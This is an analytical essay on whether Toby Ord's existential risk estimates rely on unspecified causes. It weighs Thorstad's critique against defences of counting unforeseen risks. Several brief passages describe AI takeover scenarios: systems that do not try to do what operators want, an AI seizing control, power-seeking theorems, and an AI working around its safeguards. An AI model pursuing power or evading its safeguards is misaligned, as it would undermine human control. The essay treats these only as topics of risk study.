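# The Objection That Existential Risk Estimates Rest on Unspecified Causes

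## What the estimates say and where causes go unnamed

An existential catastrophe kills every human being or permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could become. An existential risk estimate is a stated probability that such an event will happen within a given period, usually a century. One of the best known comes from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance at about one in six over the next hundred years. Artificial intelligence accounts for more than half of that figure, and human-made dangers that nobody has identified yet account for nearly a fifth. Ord's critics, chiefly the philosopher David Thorstad, object that probabilities this large should not rest on unspecified causes.

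Ord and Thorstad come from similar circles. Ord helped create effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the best ways to do good, and he worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Thorstad, now at Vanderbilt University, held a post at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Effective altruist donors helped fund both institutes.

### What the probability is a probability of

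Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird lists three forms it can take: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a dystopia with no way out. So a nuclear war that killed most people would not count if the survivors rebuilt, while a permanent worldwide tyranny would count even if nobody died. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, complain that such definitions build a particular view of the good future into what looks like a measurement. Under an older definition by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose papers did most to shape the field, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would also have suffered an existential catastrophe. If Ord is right that the total risk is one in six, the chance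 of extinction alone must be lower, but his table gives no separate figure for it.

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview published by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), Ord dates an existential catastrophe by the point of no return rather than by the deaths. For an asteroid, that would be the last moment when a deflection mission or stored food could still have prevented the catastrophe. Climate change could therefore cause an existential catastrophe this century even if its victims die in a later one.

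Ord's numbers are credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities and need not come from counting past cases. Counting helps most with asteroids. Astronomers put the chance of a strike by one more than ten kilometres across at about one in 1.5 million in an average century. They put it at a hundredth of that or less in the coming century because they have plotted the orbits of the asteroids they have found. But someone still has to judge whether people would survive a strike, and Ord's table gives his own judgement. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he had kept his subjective estimates separate there, and that he did not expect the preceding pages to compel readers to share them. He gave numbers because a phrase like "serious risk" could mean one in a million or something far higher.

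### Ord's table

Ord lists eleven causes and gives his credence that each will bring about an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. The rows below follow his list as reproduced in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The last column is calculated from these figures.

| Cause | Chance within 100 years | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 52.7% |
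| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 17.6% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 17.6% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 10.5% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | below 0.001% |
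| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | below 0.001% |

The eleven chances add up to about 0.19, somewhat more than one in six (0.167). Adding them overstates the total risk because it double-counts futures in which two of these catastrophes would have struck. If the causes were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 0.18, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to one in six.

Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together account for about 1.6% of the sum, and eruptions, impacts and exploding stars for about 0.05%. Ord keeps all the natural estimates low because humanity has survived for roughly 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1% chance of extinction in each century, the odds of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. The argument covers both known and undiscovered natural hazards, provided that natural risk has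 not been rising. There is no comparable record for technologies that are a few decades old or do not exist yet, which is why all the large estimates in the table are for risks from human activity.

Two of the rows have names that are easy to confuse. "Other anthropogenic risks" covers specific hazards. According to Aird, Ord means dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes that space missions bring back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. Splitting the row's 1 in 50 evenly among the five would give each 1 in 250, four times the figure for nuclear war, so Ord must rate at least one of them that high. Aird found this surprising but did not claim it was wrong. "Unforeseen anthropogenic risks" is a catch-all, the category that covers everything a list of possibilities leaves out. Ord made it so large because people only recently discovered the biggest hazards they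 now know of. Few other lists have such a row, and Pamlin and Armstrong gave theirs 0.1% in a 2015 report.

Ord puts the risk at about one in three if people carry on as they are. He halved that to get his published figure of one in six because he expects governments and researchers to respond as the dangers become harder to ignore.

In the caption to the table, he asks readers to take the figures as showing the right order of magnitude, and adds that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For the unforeseen row, that gives a range of 1 in 90 to 1 in 10, or about 7% to 39% of the sum if the other rows stay fixed. Aird thought even this range was too narrow for the subject, and suspected that after ten years of work people might still be unsure how many zeros to put at the end. A commenter on Aird's post pointed out that a factor of three is about the largest error that rounding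 to the nearest power of ten can introduce. On a scale of powers of ten, 1 in 30 is almost exactly midway between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and the unforeseen row is probably best read as a claim that the true risk is somewhere around there.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord declined to give new estimates because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had "moved that far". He thought climate risk had fallen, because emissions were heading for the lower part of the range that scientists had considered and because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed its estimate of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a collapse in funding for arms control work. For pandemics and AI, he saw large changes but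 no clear net direction. The talk covered four of the biggest risks and left out unforeseen ones, although his estimate for those is more than thirty times his estimate for either climate change or nuclear war.

### Where the mechanism is missing

A mechanism is the sequence of steps by which a hazard would lead to existential catastrophe. For a large asteroid, the orbit leads to an impact, dust from the impact blocks the sunlight, and harvests fail, though it is somewhat uncertain whether anyone would survive. How much of Ord's total lacks a mechanism depends on how strictly the term is applied. Counting only hazards without a name gives the unforeseen row, about 18% of the sum. Adding artificial intelligence, a named hazard whose final steps are unsettled, brings the share to about 70%. Adding engineered pandemics, where some specialists deliberately withhold the details, brings it to 88%,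 and adding the five "other" hazards brings it to 98%. The objection that most of the one in six rests on unspecified causes is therefore correct only if artificial intelligence is counted among them.

Nobody can examine a hazard that has not been named. The forum essay on unknown risks divides these hazards into those that are already possible but unnoticed and those that will need technology nobody has built. More thinking might uncover the first kind, but would probably not help much with the second. The essay also describes an attempt to shrink the catch-all category by classifying every way humanity could end, which was abandoned after about a dozen entries like "global loss of motivation to reproduce". Entries that broad can include many hazards, but they are too coarse for anyone to assign them a probability. A commenter replied that Ord's named categories are already broad, so few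 future surprises would fall wholly outside them. If someone discovered a new way for AI to end civilisation, it is not obvious whether it would belong under AI or under unforeseen risks, and much of what people call unforeseen may be an unforeseen route within a hazard already on the list.

AI is the largest case of a named hazard with an unfinished route. Ord reached his 10% in two steps. He gave a 50% chance that people will build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future. The support for the 20% is general: humans control their destiny, and blackbirds and orangutans do not, because of something like intelligence, so a more intelligent rival could take that position away. Nothing in this fixes how the loss would happen. Aird counted five things that the row might cover:

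- systems that do not even try to do what their operators want;
- systems that try and make catastrophic mistakes;
- systems that faithfully serve a malicious operator;
- systems that pursue what humanity believes it values when its real values lie elsewhere;
- systems without goals of their own that upset something else, such as the balance between nuclear powers.

Ord's book focuses on an AI system that seizes control. It also mentions a slow slide into an AI-run world and deliberate misuse as threats, but Aird could not tell whether Ord's 1 in 10 estimate includes them.

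Ord's 2024 talk shows how loosely his estimate is tied to any one scenario. He said that the scenario he had concentrated on, which assumes an AI system that is inherently an agent with goals, did not directly apply to language models, since they need not be agents. He called that a big deal. He also thought that companies were now racing one another more dangerously and that governments had begun to pay attention, and he judged the overall picture mixed. These changes may have cancelled out, leaving the estimate the same. But an estimate based on the general idea of a more intelligent rival would also change little if one scenario became less likely or a critic refuted it.

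Climate change estimates have the same gap, though the numbers are far smaller. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had expected to show fairly clearly that climate change could not be much of an existential risk, but found this harder than he had thought. A paper in *Nature* ruled out, at any level of carbon dioxide, a runaway greenhouse effect that would boil away the oceans. Scientists were less sure about the moist greenhouse, a milder version that some models may allow and that might still add about 40°C. Others look for the danger in indirect effects, where warming makes some other catastrophe more likely. A commenter on a forum post, *Climate change problem profile*, wrote that essentially no serious researcher gives a significant chance to climate change causing extinction directly. On that view, nearly all of the risk is indirect, and the indirect risk also has the fewest worked-out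 steps.

Such gaps can close over time. Nuclear weapons existed from 1945, and people soon feared that a nuclear war might end humanity, but nobody described nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities cools the planet, until the early 1980s. Ord still considers the pathway incomplete. He explained that one reason he had not put nuclear war above 1 in 1,000 was that, with the arsenals of the time, there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out war to extinction, nor a solid account of how it would permanently end civilisation. The missing pathway lowered his estimate for nuclear war, yet his estimate for unforeseen risks, which have no specified pathway at all, is about 33 times higher. The two estimates are consistent, because scientists have spent decades looking for a route from nuclear war to extinction, and their failure to find one is evidence against it. Nobody can have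 done the same for a hazard that nobody has thought of. It is less clear whether this difference justifies a factor of 33.

With engineered pandemics, causes go unnamed partly because of secrecy. Biosecurity specialists use the term "infohazard" for information that could do harm if it spread, such as a description of how a pathogen might end civilisation. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, reports that he had "a hard time" getting effective altruists to tell him directly what the threat was supposed to be. Some people inside the field have the same trouble. A biosecurity researcher, in *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, describes junior members who defer to senior ones without following their reasoning, and senior ones who disagree about what is safe to say. The researcher gives the example of buying powered respirators for 1% of the world's population,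 which would cost about $40 billion at $500 each and last around five years. Justifying that purchase would require a fairly detailed account of the pathogen the respirators are meant to stop.

Somebody could check a withheld mechanism, but not an unnamed hazard. A panel with the right clearance could read the threat models and report whether they are coherent, much as defence ministries share secrets with those who need to know them. Until then, outsiders have only testimony, and if junior specialists have taken their view from senior ones, agreement among fifty may be little better evidence than agreement among five. The researcher does not ask for less caution, and thinks the danger from such information is very real. One commenter on the post observed that advocates can defend most biosecurity policies in public by pointing to natural pandemics and laboratory accidents, without discussing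 deliberate attacks. That may well be enough for policy, but it does not support Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. He puts natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000 and told Wiblin and colleagues that not much of the engineered risk comes from research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Most of his figure comes from people who would build a pathogen to cause mass death, and specialists are least willing to describe those scenarios.

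## The objection: risk moves to whatever cannot be examined

Ord gives lower risk estimates for well-studied hazards than for poorly understood ones. Thorstad thinks bad reasoning produces this pattern. In his blog series *Exaggerating the risks*, he calls it the "regression to the inscrutable", meaning that effective altruists "place increasing confidence in the least evidentially and scientifically tractable risks". He defended the charge at length in *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast.

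### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises, and as strongly as Thorstad's remarks allow, the argument is this:

1. Human extinction within a century is unlikely on its face. Many species last for millions of years, and humans are unusually numerous, widespread and able to defend themselves.
2. Several hazards once looked capable of causing extinction, among them asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war. Researchers examined them one by one and found extinction unlikely in each case.
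3. Most of what remains in the high estimates comes from future biotechnology and future AI, where there is little evidence about how extinction would happen.
4. The claims about these remaining hazards resemble the claims that failed.
5. If similar claims fail whenever someone can check them, confidence in the unchecked ones should fall too, unless there is independent evidence that at least one of them is true.
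6. Nobody has independent evidence that extinction this century is likely.
7. So the estimates for biotechnology and AI should come down, and the total should come down with them.

The objection starts from base rates. A species that lasts a million years has an average extinction risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century, and Ord's estimate of one in six is roughly 1,700 times that. Ord accepts a low figure for natural hazards but not for human-made ones. Other species' lifespans cannot settle whether he is right, because none of them had modern technology.

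Thorstad also limits his claims to extinction, partly because other permanent disasters are much harder to model. His conclusion therefore does not apply to whatever part of Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI covers people surviving without control over their future. He told Pierson and Gibert that it would be worth considering the view that extinction is unlikely but other permanent disasters are fairly likely and severe.

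People on both sides mostly agree that the familiar hazards are unlikely to kill everyone. Thorstad credits effective altruists with showing this for nuclear war, which makes it harder to accuse them of plain alarmism. Ord concedes that the evidence on AI is thin, calling AI "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book" in a passage quoted in a forum post by Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has written on AI risk.

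The dispute is over whether the failure of some risk claims should lower confidence in claims that nobody has been able to check. Thorstad compares effective altruists to the boy who cried wolf and asks where the earlier wolves were, although in the fable a wolf does eventually come. Pierson suggested a more charitable reading. Researchers can show that an asteroid is unlikely to end humanity but cannot yet show the same for AI, so any remaining worry should attach to the hazards that have not been shown to be unlikely. Thorstad agreed that any substantial near-term risk would have to come from such sources, but he disagreed about the total. He said that when the more plausible stories failed, the obscure ones should have gone "down pretty heavily, too", and he accepted Gibert's comparison with the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence in a book but still expects it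 to contain a mistake. He is reluctant to give his own total, but has said it would be a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's, which makes it something like 1 in 600.

Garfinkel noticed the same pattern and explained it without assuming that anyone had made a mistake. Suppose that people who first hear of a hazard reasonably give it a 10% chance of ending in existential catastrophe, and think it 90% likely that a clear analysis would make them less worried. Researchers then analyse the hazards they can, and most of those estimates drop, while the estimates for hazards they can't analyse stay near 10%. Someone can expect that AI would probably look less dangerous if people understood it better and still be right to keep the 10% estimate, because a credence has to equal the average of the credences its holder expects to have after learning more. If nine analyses out of ten would lower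 the estimate to 0.1%, the tenth would have to raise it to about 99%.

This defence works only if 10% was a sensible starting estimate, and Thorstad has a reason to doubt that it was. He treats every forecast as a mixture of true signal, random noise and the shared biases of the forecaster's community. He thinks the signal in forecasts about the next century's technology is so weak that other people should almost completely discount them. He has also seen communities change their estimates of particular extinction risks together, by orders of magnitude. But even if a 10% forecast is only noise and bias, that is no evidence that the true risk is small. Thorstad still needs his base rates to justify a much lower number.

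Thorstad also needs evidence that people have shifted their estimates of risk toward the obscure hazards. Ord's table records one person's view at one time, so it can show that risk is concentrated in those hazards but not that anybody shifted it there. Showing a shift would require estimates by the same people from before and after researchers examined the better-understood hazards. The closest evidence he offers is that some of the people who now fear AI once feared nanotechnology in much the same way.

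### Climate change

Thorstad began his series with climate change because it is among the hazards with the most evidence, and because he thought Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 was far too high. Ord had looked for a direct route to existential catastrophe by examining greenhouse effects strong enough to make the planet uninhabitable. For more ordinary routes, Thorstad drew on *Climate change and longtermism*, a book-length report by John Halstead, a researcher who is part of effective altruism.

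Halstead puts the chance of 6°C of warming under current policies well below 1%, though it once seemed to be above 10%. If people burned all the fossil fuels, the most likely warming would be 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C. He describes rising seas flooding parts of Asia, crops failing, drought in countries that farm with rainwater, and worse heat stress in the tropics. The worst harm falls on poor countries that did the least to cause the warming.

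These harms could kill a very large number of people, but to cause extinction they would also have to reach every cool region and defeat every attempt to adapt. Thorstad says the worst cases worry him a great deal, but that extinction is very unlikely even in those cases.

A comment on the *Climate change problem profile* post quotes a guess that the indirect existential risk from climate change is at most ten times the direct risk, or something like 1 in 1,000. That implies a direct risk of around 1 in 10,000, so about nine-tenths of the estimated risk would be indirect. Thorstad's pattern would then appear within a single hazard.

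The indirect risk is also limited, because each indirect route ends in some other catastrophe and cannot be more likely than that catastrophe. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. If he is right, warming could contribute that much through nuclear war only if it were a cause of every nuclear war that ended humanity. So an indirect figure of 1 in 1,000 has to depend partly on engineered pandemics, AI or something unforeseen, and nobody can estimate it any better than they can estimate those.

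*Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, another forum essay, rejects examining hazards one at a time. It argues that food, finance, trade and climate are now so closely connected that the danger may lie in the whole system crossing a threshold, which people looking for separate "kill mechanisms" will miss. This is a fair criticism of the elimination argument, because hazards that could not kill everyone separately might do so in combination. However, a claim that the danger lies in interactions too complex to predict is also a clear example of what Thorstad objects to. The reply is stronger where researchers can study the interactions, for instance by modelling harvest failures on several continents in the same year.

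Even if Thorstad is entirely right about climate change, Ord's estimate of one in six would barely move, because climate change contributes only about half a per cent of the sum. It matters much more to Thorstad's own total. Ord's figures for climate change, nuclear war and other environmental damage add up to 3 in 1,000, or 1 in 333, which is already more than 1 in 600. Thorstad therefore cannot reach a total that low by cutting the AI and pandemic figures alone. He also has to show that Ord's figures for the well-studied hazards are too high.

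If Ord overestimated climate risk, where evidence was plentiful, he may have overestimated other risks by more where evidence was scarce. But nobody knows the true chance of a climate catastrophe, so Thorstad's view that Ord's estimate is too high is also a judgement. Ord could not quite rule the danger out, so his 1 in 1,000 may be mostly an allowance for being wrong.

### An argument that specialists will not share

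Engineered pandemics contribute about 33 times as much as climate change to Ord's total risk estimate. Thorstad says he has written a great deal on the subject and has tried and failed to find an argument that a pandemic could end humanity. He says only one mammal species is known to have died out through a pandemic, a rat that lived on a single island. Humans live almost everywhere and can develop vaccines, and some are always at sea in nuclear submarines. This is good evidence that natural pandemics are unlikely to end humanity, and Ord largely agrees, but it is much weaker evidence about a pathogen designed to kill as many people as possible.

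So the case depends on deliberate attacks. When Thorstad pressed effective altruists for the argument, they told him it was an information hazard. He asked one very senior figure why they did not take it to the CIA, and got no response. The question was reasonable, because a government agency can be told a secret without publishing it. The lack of a reply does not prove much, because someone who had briefed an intelligence agency would be unlikely to tell a critic.

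How much weight an outsider should give to a report of a convincing but secret argument depends on how much more often people would make such a report if the argument were sound than if it were flawed. As an invented example, suppose an outsider gives a 1% credence to the claim that somebody could build a pandemic capable of ending humanity. If the claim is true, specialists will say they have a secret argument for it 90% of the time. If it is false, they will still say so 60% of the time, because honest people can persuade one another of a flawed argument when nobody else gets to attack it. Hearing the report should then raise the outsider's credence from 1% to about 1.5%.

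Now suppose a sceptic with security clearance reads the argument and endorses it, and that such a person would endorse 90% of sound arguments and 10% of flawed ones. The outsider's credence should then rise from 1% to about 8%. The specialists are equally honest with or without the review, and the credence rises because somebody tried to break the argument and then endorsed it.

The secrecy may still be justified. A specialist who knows of a workable attack has good reason to keep it from a philosopher with a public blog, because the details that would persuade him would also help an attacker. It is plausible that somebody would want them, since the Soviet Union ran a large programme to turn pathogens into weapons that would cause mass civilian deaths. Responsible specialists will not publish the mechanism if the danger is real, and there is no mechanism to publish if it is not. Outsiders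 should expect no public argument in either case, so its absence is only weak evidence that the risk is low and no evidence that it is high.

Specialists could probably say more than they do without revealing anything dangerous. Thorstad agrees that effective altruists were right to call for pandemic preparation before COVID-19, and objects only to the further claim that a pandemic could end humanity. The argument for that claim depends on how many people a pathogen could kill and whether the survivors could keep going. Specialists may have to keep the first part secret, but for the second they could state a death toll and ask outside experts on food supply, remote communities and historical recoveries whether people would recover from it. These experts would not need to know anything about the pathogen.

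The argument about AI is easier to examine because its supporters publish it. Some of them use formal theorems to argue that AI systems with a wide variety of goals would tend to seek power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that the theorems do not establish this, and other people can check his work whether or not he is right. He calls both hazards inscrutable, but the evidence about AI is hard to interpret, while some people say they have evidence about engineered pandemics that they will not share.

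### Whose starting point counts

In his post *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad argues that each of these claims is not very plausible to begin with and that nobody has offered enough evidence for it. The first point gives a low prior, the credence a person holds before taking the evidence into account, and the second leaves the credence near that prior. He was criticising what he calls the nontrivial probability gambit, in which defenders give a strong claim a small but real probability and rely on the enormous stakes to make the claim matter.

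Only the first of Thorstad's two points supports a low estimate of the risk. When evidence is insufficient, people should stay close to their initial estimates. Someone who began at 10% could agree with everything he says about the evidence and remain at 10%.

Thorstad does offer a reason for starting with a low probability. People can invent any number of dramatic claims about the long-term future, and most of these claims exclude one another. If no two of a thousand claims can both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1, so the average is at most 1 in 1,000. That is a good reason to distrust any one detailed story, but it applies less well to a broad claim such as "AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century", which many different stories would make true. Each story may be very improbable, but their probabilities add up. David Mathers, a commenter on the post, made a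 related point in defence of another claim Thorstad rejects, that existential risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. Mathers thought it deserved more credence than the silly examples Thorstad had compared it with, partly because it could come true in many more ways.

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher whom the post criticises, objected that Thorstad treats his own priors as the default. Chappell finds many of Thorstad's assumptions "extremely strong and antecedently implausible", including, as he reads Thorstad, the assumption that people could not possibly settle other star systems within the next two thousand years. He wrote that it is "just stacking the deck" to insist that the other side supply extensive argument while one's own starting point needs none. He suggested that both sides step back to neutral ground, where anyone who wants to change another person's mind must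 offer an argument. He added that people can call a house fire implausible and still think it likely enough to insure against.

Under Chappell's rule, Thorstad cannot accuse people of bad reasoning merely because they start at 1 in 6, and a reader who starts at 1 in 600 also has no reason to change that estimate until somebody provides one. The rule is fair for conducting an argument, but it does not help someone without a firm starting point choose one.

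Asking what most informed people think may not settle the matter. In the same thread, Thorstad wrote that almost all his academic readers are less confident than he is in many of the claims he criticises, and that journals mostly reject his papers because editors or referees think those claims too weak to be worth answering. One editor described some of the arguments examined in one of his papers as "silly napkin-math". Mathers was not convinced that this reflected philosophers in general. He guessed that most would call such claims definitely quite unlikely and otherwise have no idea, and he pointed out that the eminent philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers had defended some of the ideas. An editor may also never have studied the question, so an editor's first impression deserves the same caution as the specialists' reports about pandemics.

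Thorstad has conceded much of this. When Gibert asked how far the dispute was about priors, he replied, "All of it, all of the disagreement is about priors." He said that when he sits down with effective altruists, they usually agree within an hour that there is not much evidence for claims such as existential risk from AI. Then he calls the claims crazy, they call them plausible, and neither side has any more reasons to offer. He also said that by an "extraordinary" claim, the kind that is supposed to need extraordinary evidence, he just means an implausible one.

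Garfinkel had come to a similar view of the AI debate. Some people who are very worried about AI ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone. He thinks they are starting from a high credence, perhaps close to 50%, that evidence would have to lower. He tends to start from a low credence and wait for arguments to raise it. He does not claim to know how people should choose between these starting points, and finds it a little unclear what a "prior" means in such a case.

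"All" probably overstates it, because two of Thorstad's arguments should carry some weight even with people who start from different estimates. One is based on how long species usually last. The other is that several hazards looked deadly until researchers examined them. Someone who first gave each of those hazards 10%, then saw the figures collapse, has reason to trust first reactions less. How much less depends on how closely AI and engineered pandemics resemble the hazards that researchers have cleared. Ord's defenders can reply that an asteroid does not adapt to attempts to deflect it, whereas an attacker designing a pathogen can work around a vaccine, and a capable AI system might work around its safeguards. But nuclear war also involves an enemy who adapts, and Ord puts its existential risk at only 1 in 1,000.

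## The case for counting causes nobody has thought of

Ord's row for unforeseen anthropogenic risks is the clearest example of what Thorstad objects to, because nobody can describe a single hazard that belongs in it. Its defenders first point out that a total without this row treats the chance of an unlisted catastrophe as zero. Hardly anyone would defend zero, so the dispute is about how large the number should be and what could justify it.

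### Ord's reasons for 1 in 30

In a passage that Michael Dickens quotes in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, Ord imagines asking the scientific establishment of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. They would have missed most of the hazards in his book. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, began to discuss artificial intelligence seriously in the 1950s, and first demonstrated genetic engineering in the 1960s. The idea that people could warm the planet goes back to 1896 but gained support only in the 1960s and wide recognition as a danger in the 1980s. If the scientists of 1930 would have missed so much, today's scientists are probably missing something too.

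Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the figure was not lower because forecasters fifty or a hundred years ago would have struggled to name what now look like the greatest risks, and the few who tried did not do well. He was less sure why it should not be higher, and said he had "less ability to defend in that direction". Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, suggested that a century is a short time for unknown hazards to appear, though they would probably dominate over a million years. Ord thought that could be right. He added that there was a decent chance people would start handling such risks properly within the century, which would lower the risk from every cause, including unknown ones.

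None of this favours an estimate of 1 in 30 over one of 1 in 300. The 1930 exercise shows that the list would have had gaps, but not how much risk lay in them. Most of those hundred years have now passed, so a rough check is possible. Ord said in 2020 that he did not really think AI or engineered pandemics could cause a catastrophe within the following year, so on his view most of their risk was still to come. That leaves nuclear war as the main hazard that a 1930 list would have missed and that has existed for decades. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, cite President Kennedy's view that the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 were between one in three and even. They then suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of nuclear wars would cause extinction. On those figures the crisis carried a chance of extinction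 between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 2,000, and it would have taken 67 to 100 such crises to reach 1 in 30. If 10% of nuclear wars would end in existential catastrophe, a single crisis would have been enough. The amount of risk missing from a 1930 list therefore depends heavily on the share of nuclear wars that would end in existential catastrophe, which nobody knows.

### Whether newer hazards are worse

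Dickens sees a trend in Ord's table. Natural hazards have the lowest figures, hazards that arose in the twentieth century have higher ones, and hazards that need future technology have the highest. Dickens also notes that the more recently people discovered a risk, the larger it tends to look. If the trend continues, undiscovered hazards could be worse than any on the list. He finds the argument compelling but says he is no more than 50% confident it is correct.

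The dates of discovery fit the trend badly. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and that the theory linking an impact to the end of the dinosaurs dates from 1980. Asteroids are therefore among the most recently recognised dangers, yet they are second from bottom in his table. Climate change was widely recognised as a risk some thirty years after scientists began discussing the dangers of AI, and Ord rates it a hundred times less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe. His estimates fit the age of each hazard much better than the date of its discovery. A trend based on the age of hazards still supports an allowance for future technology, but it gives no reason to expect an old, unnoticed hazard to be severe.

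A bigger weakness is that the trend consists of one person's estimates, not observed catastrophes. Thorstad thinks the same figures show confidence growing where evidence is thinnest. Dickens considered a similar possibility, that all existential risks are unlikely and the new ones look worse only because people start from an estimate that is too high and have little data to lower it.

Dickens rejects this explanation for two reasons. Modern technology and global connections make most of human history a poor guide, and the United States and the Soviet Union nearly started a nuclear war more than once. These near misses are better evidence than Ord's table because they actually happened. But Dickens accepts that a nuclear war need not be an existential catastrophe. The table isn't evidence for either Dickens or Thorstad, since it would look the same if either were right.

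Dickens does find one objection convincing. It concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual task. Such a system could take control of the future, which an unnamed hazard probably could not, and a friendly one might remove most other dangers, in which case technologies invented later would matter much less. But Ord gives superintelligence only a 50% chance of arriving this century, so even if it ended every other danger at once, it would reduce the unforeseen risk by at most about half.

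Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate of 0.1% for unknown causes gives some support to ranking them high among the risks, but not to Ord's figure, which is 33 times as large. Their estimate was ten times the one they gave for synthetic biology or nanotechnology, and only AI, for which they gave a range of 0 to 10%, could exceed it. People may be setting their estimates for unknown causes by comparison with the other risks on their own lists, in which case any errors in those estimates carry over.

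### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom 2019) gives a reason to expect unnamed hazards that does not depend on anyone's table of risk estimates. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black ball so far through luck rather than care or wisdom.

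Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, so only nine states have one. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough. Szilard could not have warned other physicists without spreading the idea, and eventually any science student could have worked it out. Governments could not have collected all the glass and metal, and somebody would have destroyed one city after another. Nobody could have known in 1933 whether a bomb would be easy or hard to make.

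Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, he argues, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, countries cannot reliably solve problems together, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

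This makes it hard to set the catch-all at zero, but it does not establish Ord's figure. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either. He mentions a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe but does not rely on it. The hypothesis also includes no date, so a black ball could be centuries away.

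Engler and Fischer (2024), in *Drawing blanks and winning*, argue that if Bostrom is right, somebody needs to assess the risk. That is hard to do, because the estimate depends on how many past inventions count as draws from his urn. Suppose, for illustration, that people have drawn 1,000 inventions powerful enough to matter, none of them black, and that beforehand every possible share of black balls seemed equally likely. The chance of at least one black ball in the next 35 draws is then about 1 in 30. If 10,000 past inventions count, the chance falls to about 1 in 290. The urn image doesn't specify how many draws there have been, or whether biotechnology and AI come from the same urn as the steam engine.

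### When the analysis itself may be wrong

The arguments so far concern hazards missing from the list. Another concerns hazards that experts have examined and found to be tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Model uncertainty is the chance that it is not. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the analysis is sound, then

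P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

P(X|A) is the expert's published figure, and P(X|not A) is the risk if the analysis is flawed. Suppose an analysis puts a risk at one in a million, has a 1% chance of being wrong, and would leave a 10% risk if it were wrong. The possibility that the analysis is right contributes 0.99 × 0.000001, or just under one in a million. The possibility that it is wrong contributes 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The total is about 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

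There is some evidence for a 1% chance of error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, from a statistical model of biomedical papers, that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received the scrutiny that leading ones do. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher, though it may be lower in physics than in medicine. Ord and colleagues also looked at a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, which used an argument of about thirty steps to put the annual risk of producing a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance that the argument fails somewhere.

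Some figures are far smaller. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at Ord's former institute. At that scale, almost all the risk comes from the chance that the reasoning is wrong.

The answer depends mainly on P(X|not A), which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest term to estimate. They say people have very little idea what value to give it. The table changes only that term, keeping the published figure at one in a million and the chance of error at 1%.

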